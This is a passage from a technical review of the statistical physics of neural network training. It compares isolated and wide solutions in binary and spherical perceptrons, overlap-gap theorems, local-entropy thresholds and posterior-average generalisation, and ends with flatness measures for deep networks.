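To test the prediction, Barbier changed the acceptance rule of Monte Carlo search to favour settings whose sums stay away from the edges of the band. The search began with a very wide band and narrowed it in steps of 0.005, moving on only when the weights bore almost no resemblance to those at the start of the step. He ran it with up to ten thousand weights at densities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75. In each case it slowed down sharply near the predicted limit and rejected almost every proposed flip. It also slowed down as $N$ grew, which he attributed to the steepness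 of the new rule near the edges, and a gentler rule removed this effect. Biased search succeeds in bands where plain Monte Carlo fails, so whether a solution is reachable depends on the algorithm as well as on how the solutions are arranged.

### Where the chains disappear

No-memory chains are not the most numerous kind. In *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable*, Barbier (2026) dropped most of the no-memory assumption by allowing general correlations between solutions spaced along the chain, keeping the simple geometry only for the short stretches between them. His equations have a solution up to a certain density, beyond which it disappears:

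| Half-width of the band | Density at which chains disappear | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.15 |
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.82 |
| 1.25 | 1.33 | 2.92 |

As the density approaches this limit, the solutions along the chains become more robust. Solutions in the middle of a chain are more robust than those at its ends. These results come from an unproven calculation. It replaces the average logarithm of the number of chains with the logarithm of the average, which is justified if two independently drawn chains have no overlap. Barbier's results are consistent with that condition.

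Barbier concludes that above these densities all remaining solutions are isolated and training becomes hard. The claim about isolation is too strong as stated, because Abbe and colleagues proved that the symmetric model has clusters connected by single flips at every density below capacity. The two results are compatible if the long chains, whose ends do not resemble each other, disappear while shorter paths around robust solutions survive. Barbier also counted only one kind of chain, and he mentions other weightings that might reveal more connected regions.

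The calculation also uses a looser definition of "connected" than the theorem by Abbe and colleagues, which allows only one weight to flip at each step. The calculation lets $N$ grow first and shortens the steps afterwards, so each step still changes a small but fixed fraction of the weights.

### Overlap gaps

The strongest evidence that a problem is hard comes from proofs that certain patterns of solutions do not exist. A set of solutions has the overlap gap property if, for some $\nu_1 < \nu_2$, no two solutions in the set have an overlap $W \cdot W'/N$ between $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$.

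Proving that stable algorithms fail requires such a gap even between solutions of different but related datasets. The proof gradually replaces a dataset's patterns with new ones until none of the originals remain. A stable algorithm's output changes only slightly at each stage, and its overlap with the first output goes from 1 to close to the value for two unrelated datasets. If that value lies below the gap, the overlap must pass through the gap, so the algorithm must have failed to return a solution at some stage.

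Stronger versions of the argument involve more than two solutions. In the branching form, the datasets share their changes up to some stage and then diverge, like the branches of a tree. A stable algorithm's outputs follow the same tree, so two outputs agree more when their branches separate later. The branching overlap gap property holds when no collection of solutions has this pattern of overlaps. It can hold even when every pair of solutions in the tree would be possible on its own.

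The gap must cover every solution the algorithm might return. Typical solutions of the binary perceptron have such a gap even at densities where training is provably easy, so we can't infer anything about the rare solutions from a gap among typical ones. In the symmetric model, a gap across all pairs of solutions is impossible wherever Abbe and colleagues' widest cluster exists, because the cluster contains a path of single flips between opposite corners that passes through every possible overlap.

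Gamarnik and coauthors proved that the symmetric model has an overlap gap for narrow bands at low density, which rules out a wide class of efficient algorithms. According to Barbier and colleagues' summary, the result applies when the half-width is at most $c_1\sqrt{\alpha/\ln(1/\alpha)}$ for some constant $c_1$. Bansal and Spencer's algorithm, which processes the data in sequence, succeeds when the half-width is at least $c_0\sqrt\alpha$ for another constant $c_0$, and this has been proved for patterns of ±1. Apart from the constants, the two bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)}$, which is 2.1 at a density of 0.01 and 3.7 at one in a million.

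This theorem also shows that a problem can have connected solutions and still be hard, at least for the algorithms it covers. Those algorithms fail in these narrow bands, even though solutions exist down to an exponentially small half-width and, wherever the density is below capacity, there are connected clusters spanning a fixed fraction of the weights.

### Three accounts of the algorithmic limit

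Researchers have proposed the loss of long chains, the overlap gap and the loss of a steadily rising local entropy as explanations of where efficient algorithms stop working. Baldassi and coauthors proposed the local-entropy explanation after calculating that the steady rise ends at a density of about 0.77 in the asymmetric model.

For the symmetric model with a half-width of 1, Baldassi, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019), in *Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron*, put the change at about 1.58. They counted groups of solutions at equal distances from one another, using the replica method for large groups. At low densities they proved, rigorously except for a numerical optimisation, that exponentially many pairs of solutions exist at distances that are arbitrarily small fractions of $N$. Such pairs are necessary for a dense region but don't establish that one exists.

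At the same half-width, the accounts compare as follows:

| Account | Limit at half-width 1 | Evidence | Algorithms concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local entropy stops rising steadily | 1.58 | Replica calculation | No defined class; proposed for efficient algorithms in general |
| Overlap gap | No value; the theorem covers narrow bands at low density | Proof of failure | Stable algorithms |
| Long chains disappear | 0.98, or 0.74 for no-memory chains | Non-rigorous calculation; simulations near the no-memory limit | Searches that move in small steps |

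In both the local-entropy and overlap-gap accounts, the critical half-width at low density is proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha/\ln(1/\alpha)}$. Barbier and colleagues point out that any correct theory must be compatible with the overlap-gap theorem, so this agreement supports the local-entropy account. It doesn't show that the problem becomes easy at $c = 1.429$, because the known algorithm needs a band wider by a factor that grows as the density falls. Either a better algorithm exists or local entropy doesn't mark the true limit, and they left open which.

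At a half-width of 1, the accounts differ widely. Barbier argues that thresholds based on the presence of neighbours overestimate how far training remains easy, because a search cannot use neighbours without a path to them. He compares his result with what he calls the overlap-gap transition, the line where the most robust solutions begin to have other solutions at every distance. This line is not a theorem about algorithms. It lies close to the limit for chains in narrow bands and farther from it in wider ones.

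One objection to the chain account is that an algorithm doesn't have to travel through solutions. SBPI and reinforced message passing spend almost their whole run at settings that still make errors, or at estimates that aren't weight settings. They need a region they can enter from outside. Paths inside a region may be a sign that it can be entered this way, but they aren't required. Barbier's simulations are a better test for searches that do stay among solutions, but they stall near the no-memory limit of 0.74, so they don't confirm the higher value of 0.98.

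When Barbier's paper appeared in January 2026, it was still unknown whether any of these thresholds coincide with one another or with the true limit of efficient algorithms. The thresholds can be tested at a half-width of 1, where an efficient algorithm that reliably solved large problems at a density of, for example, 1.3 would contradict the claim that training becomes hard once long chains disappear, but would be consistent with the local-entropy threshold.

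## A posterior sample, the posterior average and the learned solution

The argument against posterior asymptotics relies on facts about solutions and algorithms, but it also assumes that the posterior describes typical solutions. For the perceptron, a single weight setting drawn at random from the posterior is a typical solution, because the posterior is the flat measure. But a Bayesian normally predicts by averaging over the whole posterior, and the average can behave differently from almost every setting in it.

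In the earlier example with three weights, two solutions remained after two patterns, (+,+,−) and (−,+,−). A posterior sample is one of these, each with probability 1/2. The posterior average of the weights is (0, +1, −1), which no binary perceptron can have. An algorithm also returns one of the two solutions, but with probabilities that depend on how it searches.

### The error of a sample and the error of the average

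In the teacher-student setting, both errors depend on one number, the overlap $q = W\cdot W'/N$ between two independent posterior samples. In a large network, almost every pair has nearly the same overlap. Given the data, the teacher has the same distribution as a posterior sample, so a sample's overlap with the teacher is also $q$. Physicists call this the Nishimori identity. By the angle formula, a single sample misclassifies new patterns at the rate

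$$p_{\text{sample}} = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos q .$$

Let $a$ be the posterior average of the weights. Two posterior samples are independent given the data, so $a\cdot a/N$ equals their average overlap, $q$. The overlap of $a$ with the teacher, $a\cdot W^T/N$, is also $q$. The vector $a$ has length $\sqrt{qN}$ and the teacher has length $\sqrt N$, so the cosine of the angle between them is $q/\sqrt q = \sqrt q$.

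Averaging predictions means letting all solutions vote on the label of a new pattern $x$, which is not obviously the same as averaging their weights. But the sums $W\cdot x$ of the different solutions form approximately a bell curve centred on $a\cdot x$, so the majority label is the sign of $a\cdot x$. The vote therefore has the error

$$p_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\sqrt q ,$$

which *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (2020) derives in the same way. If $q = 0.5$, a sample errs on 1/3 of new patterns, since $\arccos 0.5$ is 60 degrees out of 180. The average errs on 1/4, since $\arccos 0.707$ is 45 degrees. No method that sees only the data can do better than the vote on average, provided that the prior and the likelihood are correct.

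A perceptron with the weights $a$ also classifies every training pattern correctly, because each of its sums is an average of sums with the correct sign. To turn it into a binary perceptron, one can round every $a_i$ to +1 or −1. Among all binary settings, the result has the largest expected overlap with the teacher. The replica equations give its error through a number $\hat q$, which measures how much the data reveal about each weight and satisfies

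$$q = \mathbb{E}\tanh\!\big(\hat q + \sqrt{\hat q}\,z\big),$$

with $z$ a standard Gaussian number. Rounding recovers a given weight of the teacher with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{\hat q})$, where $\Phi$ is the Gaussian cumulative distribution. At $q = 0.5$, $\hat q$ is about 0.85, so rounding gets 82 per cent of the weights right, while a posterior sample gets 75 per cent right. Solving the equations at three densities gives these errors on new patterns:

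| Density | Overlap $q$ | Posterior sample | Rounded average | Posterior average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.25 | 42.0% | 35.9% | 33.3% |
| 0.89 | 0.50 | 33.3% | 27.7% | 25.0% |
| 1.22 | 0.68 | 26.2% | 21.6% | 19.1% |

### Where the learned solutions fall

Baldassi and colleagues compared the errors of typical solutions, of the reference solutions in their local-entropy calculation, and of solutions from SBPI. From worst to best, the order is:

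1. a typical solution;
2. the reference with the most crowded surroundings at a small distance, $0.025N$, and the solutions that SBPI returned;
3. the reference at the distance where local entropy reaches its maximum, which is the entropy of the whole solution set;
4. the posterior average.

The SBPI results come from 100 samples at each density, on networks with 10,001 weights. The theoretical curve for the reference at small distance ends at a density of about 1.2.

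At a density of 0.89, the table limits SBPI's error to a range less than six percentage points wide. A typical solution misclassifies 33.3 per cent of new patterns, and no algorithm that returns binary weights can get below about 27.7 per cent in a large network. SBPI does better than a typical solution, so its error must lie between these two figures.

### Why a central solution resembles the average

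Suppose that an algorithm returns the setting $w$. Since the teacher is distributed like a posterior sample, the expected overlap of $w$ with the teacher equals its average overlap with all the solutions:

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{w\cdot W^T}{N}\,\Big|\,\text{data}\right] = \frac{w\cdot a}{N}.$$

How well $w$ generalises therefore depends on its average distance from typical solutions. At $q = 0.5$, two typical solutions differ in 25 per cent of the weights, but the rounded average differs from a typical solution in only 18 per cent. SBPI's solutions err less than typical ones, so they must also be central, in the sense that they are closer to typical solutions than typical solutions are to one another.

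The same geometry probably explains why the reference at the peak of local entropy does so well. At the distance where local entropy peaks, the solutions around the reference include the typical ones. The rounded average is the binary setting with the smallest average distance to typical solutions, so a reference that is as close as possible to them should lie near the rounded average.

The experiment on handwritten digits by Baldassi and colleagues suggests the same, although it has no known teacher. As a random walk through other solutions moved away from the one found by training, the density of solutions fell and the error on new images rose.

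No known efficient algorithm draws typical solutions of a large perceptron, but message passing can estimate their average. Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina checked this with 1,000 weights and coin-toss labels in *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026), and found that the squared length of the estimated average agreed with the replica prediction for $q$. Reinforced message passing starts from such estimates, so it is not surprising that it ends up near the centre of the solutions.

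At $q = 0.5$, the rounded average still disagrees with the vote on about 14 per cent of new patterns, compared with 25 per cent for a single sample. It may also misclassify training patterns, even though the unrounded average fits them all. An algorithm that must return a solution then has to move away from the rounded average.

### When the student cannot copy the teacher

So far the student and the teacher have had the same form, which makes the posterior average the best possible predictor. *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks* (Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues, 2021) studies a student that cannot copy its teacher. Each pattern starts as $D$ numbers, and the teacher computes the label from them. A fixed random layer turns the same numbers into $N$ signs, which are the student's only input. Typical solutions are isolated here too, even when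 the student has far more weights than there are patterns.

With $D = 201$ and 603 training patterns, simulated annealing found solutions whose errors matched those of typical ones. It could do so only because the networks were small, and it stopped finding solutions at larger sizes. By contrast, focusing belief propagation, which uses coupled copies to search for regions dense with solutions, found solutions with an error close to that of the posterior average when the student had many more weights than patterns.

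They also compared the algorithms for different numbers of training patterns, keeping 20 weights per pattern, with five datasets of each size and two runs per dataset. SBPI, focusing belief propagation and BinaryNet, a version of SGD modified for binary weights, all had much lower errors than typical solutions. All these simulations used only $D = 201$, but they suggest that the posterior average can predict an algorithm's error better than a posterior sample does.

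In this setting, the posterior average's error is no longer a lower limit. Once the student is overparameterized enough, averaging only over solutions with a certain positive margin gives a lower error than averaging over all solutions. This is consistent with Bayesian theory, whose guarantee assumes that the teacher is one of the possible students. An algorithm that favours large margins could therefore outperform the flat posterior's average.

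Averaging weights also becomes unreliable in networks with several layers. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function. Averaging the original and swapped weights makes the two units identical, and the resulting network may compute a different function. Voting avoids this problem because it combines outputs, but a vote over many networks may not correspond to the centre of any region in weight space.

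### Isolated solutions that generalise perfectly

A typical solution generalises poorly because it is only one of exponentially many candidates for the teacher, most of which are far from it. Isolation is not the cause, since the teacher is as isolated as any typical solution and makes no errors.

With enough data, the order of the errors reverses. Between densities of about 1.249 and 1.492, the posterior is concentrated on the teacher, so a posterior sample and the posterior average both have almost no error. The known efficient algorithms don't find the teacher there, so what they return has a higher error than either.

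Malatesta and colleagues examined what learning algorithms can return when they cannot recover the teacher. They estimate that the wide region of solutions breaks up at a density of about 1.154, but that a wide region of settings with a few training errors persists beyond it. Their replica calculation for such regions constrains several students to a fixed overlap with one another. In simulations, a version of reinforced message passing that tolerates training errors found settings that still generalised well at densities where it could not recover the teacher. So between 1.249 and 1.492 the posterior predicts better generalisation than the algorithm achieves, whereas at lower densities a posterior sample generalises worse than the algorithm's solution.

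### How the likelihood affects isolation

The isolation of posterior samples also depends on the likelihood. With noisy labels, the posterior has a positive temperature, and each misclassified pattern multiplies the probability of a weight setting by $e^{-\beta}$, no matter how slightly the pattern crosses the boundary. Malatesta and colleagues calculated that typical settings remain isolated at every finite temperature.

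This changes if the penalty grows gradually with distance. Suppose each pattern at distance $s$ on the wrong side of the boundary multiplies a setting's probability by $e^{-\beta s^\gamma}$. According to their calculation, typical settings at positive temperature are isolated if $\gamma < 1/2$ but not if $\gamma > 1/2$. At zero temperature the penalty becomes a hard threshold again, and typical settings are again isolated.

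By the same criterion, a logistic likelihood, which is a standard choice for classifiers, should not produce isolated samples either, because it changes smoothly across the boundary. The calculation uses the replica method, so it is not a proof, and samples that are not isolated may still differ from what an algorithm returns. But even for a single neuron with binary weights, the claim that posterior samples are isolated applies to a particular posterior.

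### Predicting functions instead of weights

A theory of learning might try to predict a trained network's weights, or only its function, meaning the labels it gives to new inputs. In the perceptron the two are closely linked, because settings that differ in $dN$ weights disagree on a fraction $\arccos(1-2d)/\pi$ of new patterns. At a density of 0.4, a typical solution has no other solution within $0.001N$ weight flips, which means only that every other solution disagrees with it on at least 2 per cent of new patterns. A theory that missed this isolation could still predict errors well.

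Error rates are a harder test. At a density of 0.89, a theory that models the trained perceptron as a posterior sample predicts an error of 33.3 per cent, which is too high for SBPI by up to 5.6 percentage points. A theory that uses the posterior average predicts 25 per cent, which is too low by at least 2.7 points. The posterior average is closer only if SBPI's true error is below about 29.2 per cent, and the ordering that Baldassi and colleagues reported doesn't show whether it is.

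A theory that predicts only how fast the error falls with more data could be right about both a posterior sample and the posterior average. As $q$ approaches 1, $\arccos q$ is approximately $\sqrt{2(1-q)}$ and $\arccos\sqrt q$ is approximately $\sqrt{1-q}$. The sample's error is then about 1.41 times that of the average, however much data there is, so both errors fall at the same rate. In the binary perceptron, the jump to perfect learning comes before this regime, but the ratio is already 1.37 at $q = 0.68$.

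A correct prediction of the error is also not enough to predict the function. At $q = 0.5$, two posterior samples both have an error of 1/3 but disagree on a third of new patterns.

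## Whether the split survives in continuous and multilayer networks

SGD trains networks with real-valued weights, which can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so a solution with some margin on every training pattern can't be isolated. The spherical perceptron, for example, is a single neuron with $N$ real weights whose squares add up to $N$. Suppose every pattern has a margin of at least $\kappa$, in units where a typical weighted sum of the inputs has size 1. Moving the weights by a Euclidean distance $r$ changes any weighted sum by at most about $r$, so every setting within a distance $\kappa$ is also a solution. Most directions allow much longer moves. With a million weights, 400,000 patterns and a margin of 0.1, the weights can move a distance of about 20 in a random direction before the neuron misclassifies a pattern.

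Continuous solutions still differ in how quickly other solutions thin out around them. Suppose a teacher with random continuous weights labels the patterns, and no margin is required. A weight vector at angle $\theta$ from the teacher fits all $\alpha N$ labels with probability $(1-\theta/\pi)^{\alpha N}$, as in the binary case. For $\alpha = 0.4$, $\theta = 0.01$ and $N = 10^6$, this is about $10^{-554}$. In the binary perceptron, probabilities this small rule out nearby solutions because the number of candidates is finite. In the continuous case, the candidates fill a volume, and even a tiny fraction of that volume is positive, so the teacher has other solutions arbitrarily close to it. However, a random move of this size almost certainly makes the network misclassify at least one pattern.

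Such a solution is narrow, whereas nearly every weight setting at the same angle from a solution with a margin of 0.3 fits the data. Local entropy also applies to continuous weights if one measures the volume of solutions instead of counting them.

### A convex counterexample

A narrow solution is not necessarily hard to reach. In the spherical perceptron with zero margin, each pattern restricts the weights to one side of a plane through the origin, so the solutions lie where a convex cone meets the sphere. The shortest arc between any two solutions therefore contains only solutions.

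The same holds if the required margin is positive. A weighted average of two solutions satisfies every constraint. It is shorter than the originals, but rescaling it to the correct length only increases its sums. Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2023) note in *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* that the solutions of this model stay connected at every density up to the capacity.

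The first premise of the argument against posterior asymptotics, that almost all solutions are isolated, is therefore false for a neuron that differs from the binary perceptron only in its allowed weights. By the formulas for the two errors, a posterior sample still generalises worse than the posterior average, but here the average is also a solution once rescaled. Since this neuron has no isolated solutions, an algorithm can do better than a posterior sample without having to avoid them.

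### Negative margins and a star-shaped set

The spherical perceptron's solution space is no longer convex if the required margin is negative, which allows patterns to lie slightly on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Each pattern then excludes less than half of the sphere. On a globe, the region left after removing everything south of the equator is convex, but if only a small disc around the South Pole is removed, the shortest route between two points on opposite sides of the disc can cross it, so the remaining region is not convex.

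When the required margin is negative, rescaling the average of two solutions to their original length can violate a constraint that both solutions satisfy. Suppose the margin is −0.5 and two solutions at right angles both give some pattern a sum of exactly −0.5. Their average also gives −0.5, but it is shorter by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so rescaling lowers the sum to about −0.71, which is below the required margin.

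Annesi, Lauditi and colleagues (2023), in *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron*, used the replica method to calculate how many errors occur along such arcs. Between two typical solutions there are always some. Between a typical solution and a sufficiently robust one there are none. The geometry explains why. Let $\kappa$ be the required margin, $k$ the margin of the robust solution and $p$ the overlap between the two. A pattern whose sum is $\kappa$ at one end of the arc and $k$ at the other satisfies its constraint along the whole arc exactly when

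$$k \ge p\,\kappa .$$

Annesi and colleagues found that, for a required margin of −0.5 and a density of 1, $k$ must be at least about −0.171, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.34.

Two typical solutions are therefore connected by a path of two arcs that meet at a robust solution. A set is star-shaped if it contains at least one point from which a straight path to every other point stays inside the set. Here the robust solutions, which are exponentially rare, serve as such points for almost all the others. *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network* (2025) reports the same structure for a more complex model in the overparameterized regime, where the network has many more weights than it needs to fit the data. Barbier also recognised this structure in his chains of solutions for the symmetric binary perceptron, whose most robust solutions lie in the middle.

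The star shape depends on the density being low enough for the simplest replica assumption to hold. At higher densities, typical solutions of the negative-margin model form clusters within clusters. Baldassi and colleagues' calculation indicates that these solutions are still not isolated, since at densities up to the capacity each has many other solutions at every distance. However, *Structure of solutions to continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (2025) raises the possibility that for some parameters most of the solution space is connected but small regions are isolated from it.

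Baldassi and colleagues also found that the widest regions break up at a density below the capacity. Unlike in the binary perceptron, this doesn't seem to stop efficient algorithms, which kept finding solutions almost up to the capacity in the team's simulations. So training can succeed without wide regions when the weights are continuous. Nobody has proved that training stays easy all the way to the capacity. One message-passing algorithm would work arbitrarily close to it if the model had no overlap gap, but whether the model has one is still an open question.

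### Which solutions the algorithms return

Annesi and colleagues ran several algorithms on the model with a required margin of −0.5 and compared their solutions with typical ones. They also tested whether an error-free arc connected each solution to the most robust one they could find.

| Algorithm | Robustness of its solutions | Where the arcs begin to contain errors |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron algorithm with small steps | Lower than typical | Below the density at which the simplest replica assumption fails |
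| Simulated annealing, cooled carefully | About typical | Close to that density |
| SGD on the cross-entropy loss | Higher than typical | At a higher density, close to the break-up of the widest regions |

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, keeps decreasing as the network moves correctly classified patterns further from the boundary, which would explain the extra robustness. Error-free arcs also connected solutions from separate SGD runs, although they do not connect typical solutions.

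This model therefore still has a gap between typical and learned solutions, but the difference is one of degree. Simulated annealing finds approximately typical solutions here, whereas in large binary perceptrons it finds none. Whether learned solutions are more or less robust than typical ones also depends on the algorithm. The perceptron algorithm's solutions are rare under the flat measure because they are less robust, so an atypical solution is not necessarily wide.

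### Two-layer networks

Much of the theory for networks with a hidden layer still concerns binary weights. *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues, 2021) calculates that wide regions form where the neighbourhoods of high-margin solutions merge, but its two-layer networks have binary weights. For continuous weights, *Shaping the learning landscape in neural networks around wide flat minima* (Baldassi, Pittorino and Zecchina, 2020) shows that wide flat regions exist in networks with one hidden layer. The 2023 study of typical and atypical solutions notes that this earlier work didn't follow how the regions change as weights are added. The existence of wide solutions also doesn't show that typical ones are isolated, and with continuous weights a typical solution with positive slack can be narrow but not isolated.

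Baldassi and colleagues trained a committee machine with nine hidden units and continuous weights to fit 10,005 patterns. In this network, each hidden unit receives its own share of the inputs, and the majority of their outputs sets the label. Neither SGD nor focusing belief propagation reliably found a solution with fewer than about 3,600 weights. Just above that number, separate SGD runs on the same data still ended far apart, whereas in a convex model they would be expected to converge on a single point as the solutions ran out. Small random changes to the weights caused few training errors, especially in the solutions from focusing belief propagation, which also generalised slightly better. However, the study didn't calculate what typical solutions of this network look like, so it doesn't show whether the algorithms avoided them.

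A calculation published in September 2026 does make that comparison. Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta (2026), in *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine*, studied a continuous committee machine that learns from a teacher of the same form. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, and "typical" refers to the settings that minimise this total. If the teacher's labels are real numbers, the typical minimisers are connected. If the labels are +1 or −1, the picture depends on the amount of data:

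- With few patterns per weight, the minimisers are connected.
- With more patterns and a weak penalty, they split into a hierarchy of clusters.
- With more patterns still, a single minimum close to the teacher takes over.

In networks with 2,000 weights and 20 hidden units, gradient descent's results matched the predictions for these typical minimisers in test error, length of the weight vector, overlap with the teacher and curvature of the loss. The match held even in the clustered phase. So the solutions gradient descent found here looked typical, and there was no split like the one in the binary perceptron.

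This is direct evidence against extending the perceptron result to every nonconvex network, but it has limits. The penalty excludes many settings that fit the data, so these minimisers are a different population from the solutions under a flat measure. Matching averages also don't prove that gradient descent picks each minimiser with the right probability. Finally, the hidden units share no inputs, and *Partial local entropy and anisotropy in deep weight spaces* (2020) warns that such tree-like networks can be too crude a model of fully connected ones, especially as depth increases.

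For deep networks, the best-established result concerns connectivity. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a review by Huang and Deng (2026), describes a theorem by Nguyen for sufficiently overparameterized networks with piecewise-linear activations. For any level of the training loss, the parameter settings at or below that level form one connected set. This includes the set of global minima, so no solution is isolated. In practice, researchers have also found curved low-loss paths between separately trained networks, where a straight line would cross a region of high loss. The theorem does not determine how much of the connected set is narrow or where in it SGD will stop.

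### Adding weights without making them continuous

Modern networks also differ from the perceptron in that they often have far more weights than training examples. To study this surplus on its own, Baldassi and colleagues added weights to the student that cannot copy its teacher, keeping them all binary.

In this random-feature model, a fixed layer of random weights $F_{ki}$ converts the $D$ numbers $z_k$ of each input into $N$ features,

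$$x_i = \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}F_{ki}z_k\right),$$

and the student has one binary weight for each feature. The number of patterns $P$ and the dimension $D$ fix the task. Increasing $N$ then makes the student larger without changing what it has to learn.

The replica calculation gives two thresholds as the number of weights grows. Solutions begin to exist at the interpolation transition, and wide regions crowded with solutions appear later, at the local-entropy transition. With two patterns per input dimension, these transitions occur at about 1.045 and 0.906 patterns per weight ($P/N$). A student with 1,000 patterns to fit therefore has solutions once it has about 957 weights, but no wide dense regions until it has about 1,104. Between those sizes, the solutions are isolated or belong to small clusters.

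Baldassi and colleagues located the second threshold by counting the solutions around typical solutions with a given margin. For a large enough student, the number of solutions around the most robust ones, those with the maximum margin, rises steadily with distance. The threshold is the density at which the rise is no longer steady even around these solutions. This method probably underestimates the threshold, because other solutions might have slightly better surroundings, but the error seems smaller than their experiments could detect.

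The prediction was tested with 603 patterns in 201 dimensions and a student that was gradually enlarged. The four algorithms were simulated annealing, SBPI, focusing belief propagation and BinaryNet, the version of SGD for binary weights. None fitted the data before the student had passed the second threshold, even though solutions existed at smaller sizes. Because the algorithms search in very different ways, their common failure makes the second threshold a plausible limit on training in this model. However, the experiment used only one value of the input dimension, and it does not prove that every efficient algorithm fails below the threshold.

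Even in very large student networks, isolated solutions remain exponentially more numerous than those in the dense regions, so although overparameterization makes these regions available, typical solutions still lie outside them. The spherical perceptron has no isolated solutions because its weights are continuous, whereas the weights of a binary network remain discrete however large it is.

### Searching for wide regions in deep networks

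If wide regions contain better solutions, a training method could look for them deliberately. Entropy-SGD, an early method of this kind for continuous weights, replaces the ordinary loss $L$ with

$$L_\gamma(W) = -\log\int e^{-L(W')-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|W-W'\|^2}\,dW' .$$

This quantity is low if many settings $W'$ near $W$ have a low loss, and $\gamma$ controls how near they must be. Its gradient is $\gamma(W-\langle W'\rangle)$, where $\langle W'\rangle$ is the average of the nearby settings, weighted as in the integral. The algorithm estimates this average with a short run of noisy gradient steps, then moves $W$ towards it. Replicated SGD instead trains coupled copies of the network, as the searches for the binary perceptron do.

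One can also measure the local entropy of an individual trained network. Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues (2020) did so in *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima* for a fully connected committee machine with 784 inputs and nine hidden units, trained on a reduced set of clothing images. They used belief propagation to estimate the volume of solutions around the weights each algorithm returned. *Wide flat minima and optimal generalization in classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* (2020) reports that in a simpler task, separating two overlapping Gaussian clouds of points, the weights with the lowest possible error lie in regions of high local entropy.

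Ordinary training also finds fairly flat solutions. Baldassi and colleagues used standard optimisers to train two kinds of deep network, varying the number of weights. The first had five hidden layers and classified 10,000 handwritten digits as odd or even from ten summary numbers per image. The second had four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer and classified the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. Once a network had enough weights to fit its data, separate runs found solutions that were far apart and tolerated small random changes to their weights. Larger networks generally had lower test errors.

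On the digit task, however, a deliberately bad starting point led to a different final test error, so what training finds depends on where it starts as well as on the landscape. The study also could not sample typical solutions of these deep networks, so it shows that the learned solutions are flat, but not that they are flatter than typical ones.

A more recent test used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which lowers the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the current weights. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, compared it with AdamW, a widely used optimiser, and found that SAM reached larger low-loss regions. For a fully connected network on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, the gains in test accuracy were small:

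| Optimiser | Trained on 60 images | Trained on 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| SAM | 67.8% | 97.8% |
| SGD | 68.1% | 97.9% |

Plain SGD, which doesn't explicitly seek flat regions, did slightly better than SAM on this task. SAM helped most on a toy problem with points arranged in a spiral, when there were few examples. These results support a modest advantage from seeking width, but they don't suggest that width accounts for most of a network's ability to generalise.

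### Width depends on how one scales the weights

Many deep networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged but can greatly alter the curvature of the loss.

Suppose a network with one hidden unit computes $v\max(0,wx)$ and must output 1 when $x=1$. With a squared loss of $\frac12(vw-1)^2$, every positive pair with $vw=1$ is a solution, and its total curvature is $v^2+w^2$. This equals 2 for $v=w=1$ and about 100 for $v=10$ and $w=0.1$, although both networks compute the same function. A correlation between raw curvature and test error could therefore reflect the scale of the weights rather than any property of the function.

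Local entropy does not resolve this ambiguity in the example, although Huang and Deng suggest that it does so by considering a whole neighbourhood. The solutions and near-solutions form a strip along the curve $vw=1$, and the strip is about one seventh as wide around the second pair as around the first, so a small ball of fixed radius contains about one seventh as much low-loss area there. Local entropy avoids the problem only if the scale is fixed first, as in the perceptron models, where the weights are binary or the weight vector has a fixed length.

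Before comparing solutions, Baldassi and colleagues set the length of the weights into each hidden unit of their deep networks to one and passed the scaling factor on to the next layer. They then reordered the hidden units of one network to match the other as closely as possible, which removes differences due only to swapped units. Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) developed the approach in *Deep Networks on Toroids*, which studies flat regions and the paths between them after removing both the scaling and reordering symmetries.

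Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, gives a mathematical version. It treats all settings related by a symmetry as a single point and measures the total curvature in the resulting space. Suppose SGD with batch size $B$ and step size $\eta$ has reached a solution that fits every example, and that its next step would not, on average, enlarge a small squared displacement from that solution. The curvature is then at most

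$$\frac{2B}{\eta}.$$

For batches of five and a step size of 0.1, the limit is 100. Small batches and large steps thus exclude sharper solutions, because the random steps would push the weights away from them. Miyagawa also proves that low curvature limits how much the output changes with the input near the training data, and bounds the test error under further assumptions about how well the training data cover the input space.

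In a check on a ReLU network with ten hidden units and 25 examples, all 11 stable combinations of batch size and step size satisfied the curvature bound. The correction removes the dependence on symmetries, but the curvature still depends on how one chooses to measure distance in the new space.

### Wide minima that generalise badly

Even after correcting for scale, a wide solution can have a high test error. Fan and colleagues trained networks on data sets of very different sizes, then measured all of them on the same small training set. The network trained on 60,000 digits also fits any 60 of them, so it is a solution of the small problem. They estimated the size of the region around each solution by moving away from it in 500 random directions, adjusted for the scale of the weights, and recording how far they could go before the training loss exceeded a threshold. In $n$ dimensions the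 volume grows as the $n$-th power of this distance. With 100,000 weights, reducing the distance by 1 per cent in every direction divides the volume by about $10^{436}$.

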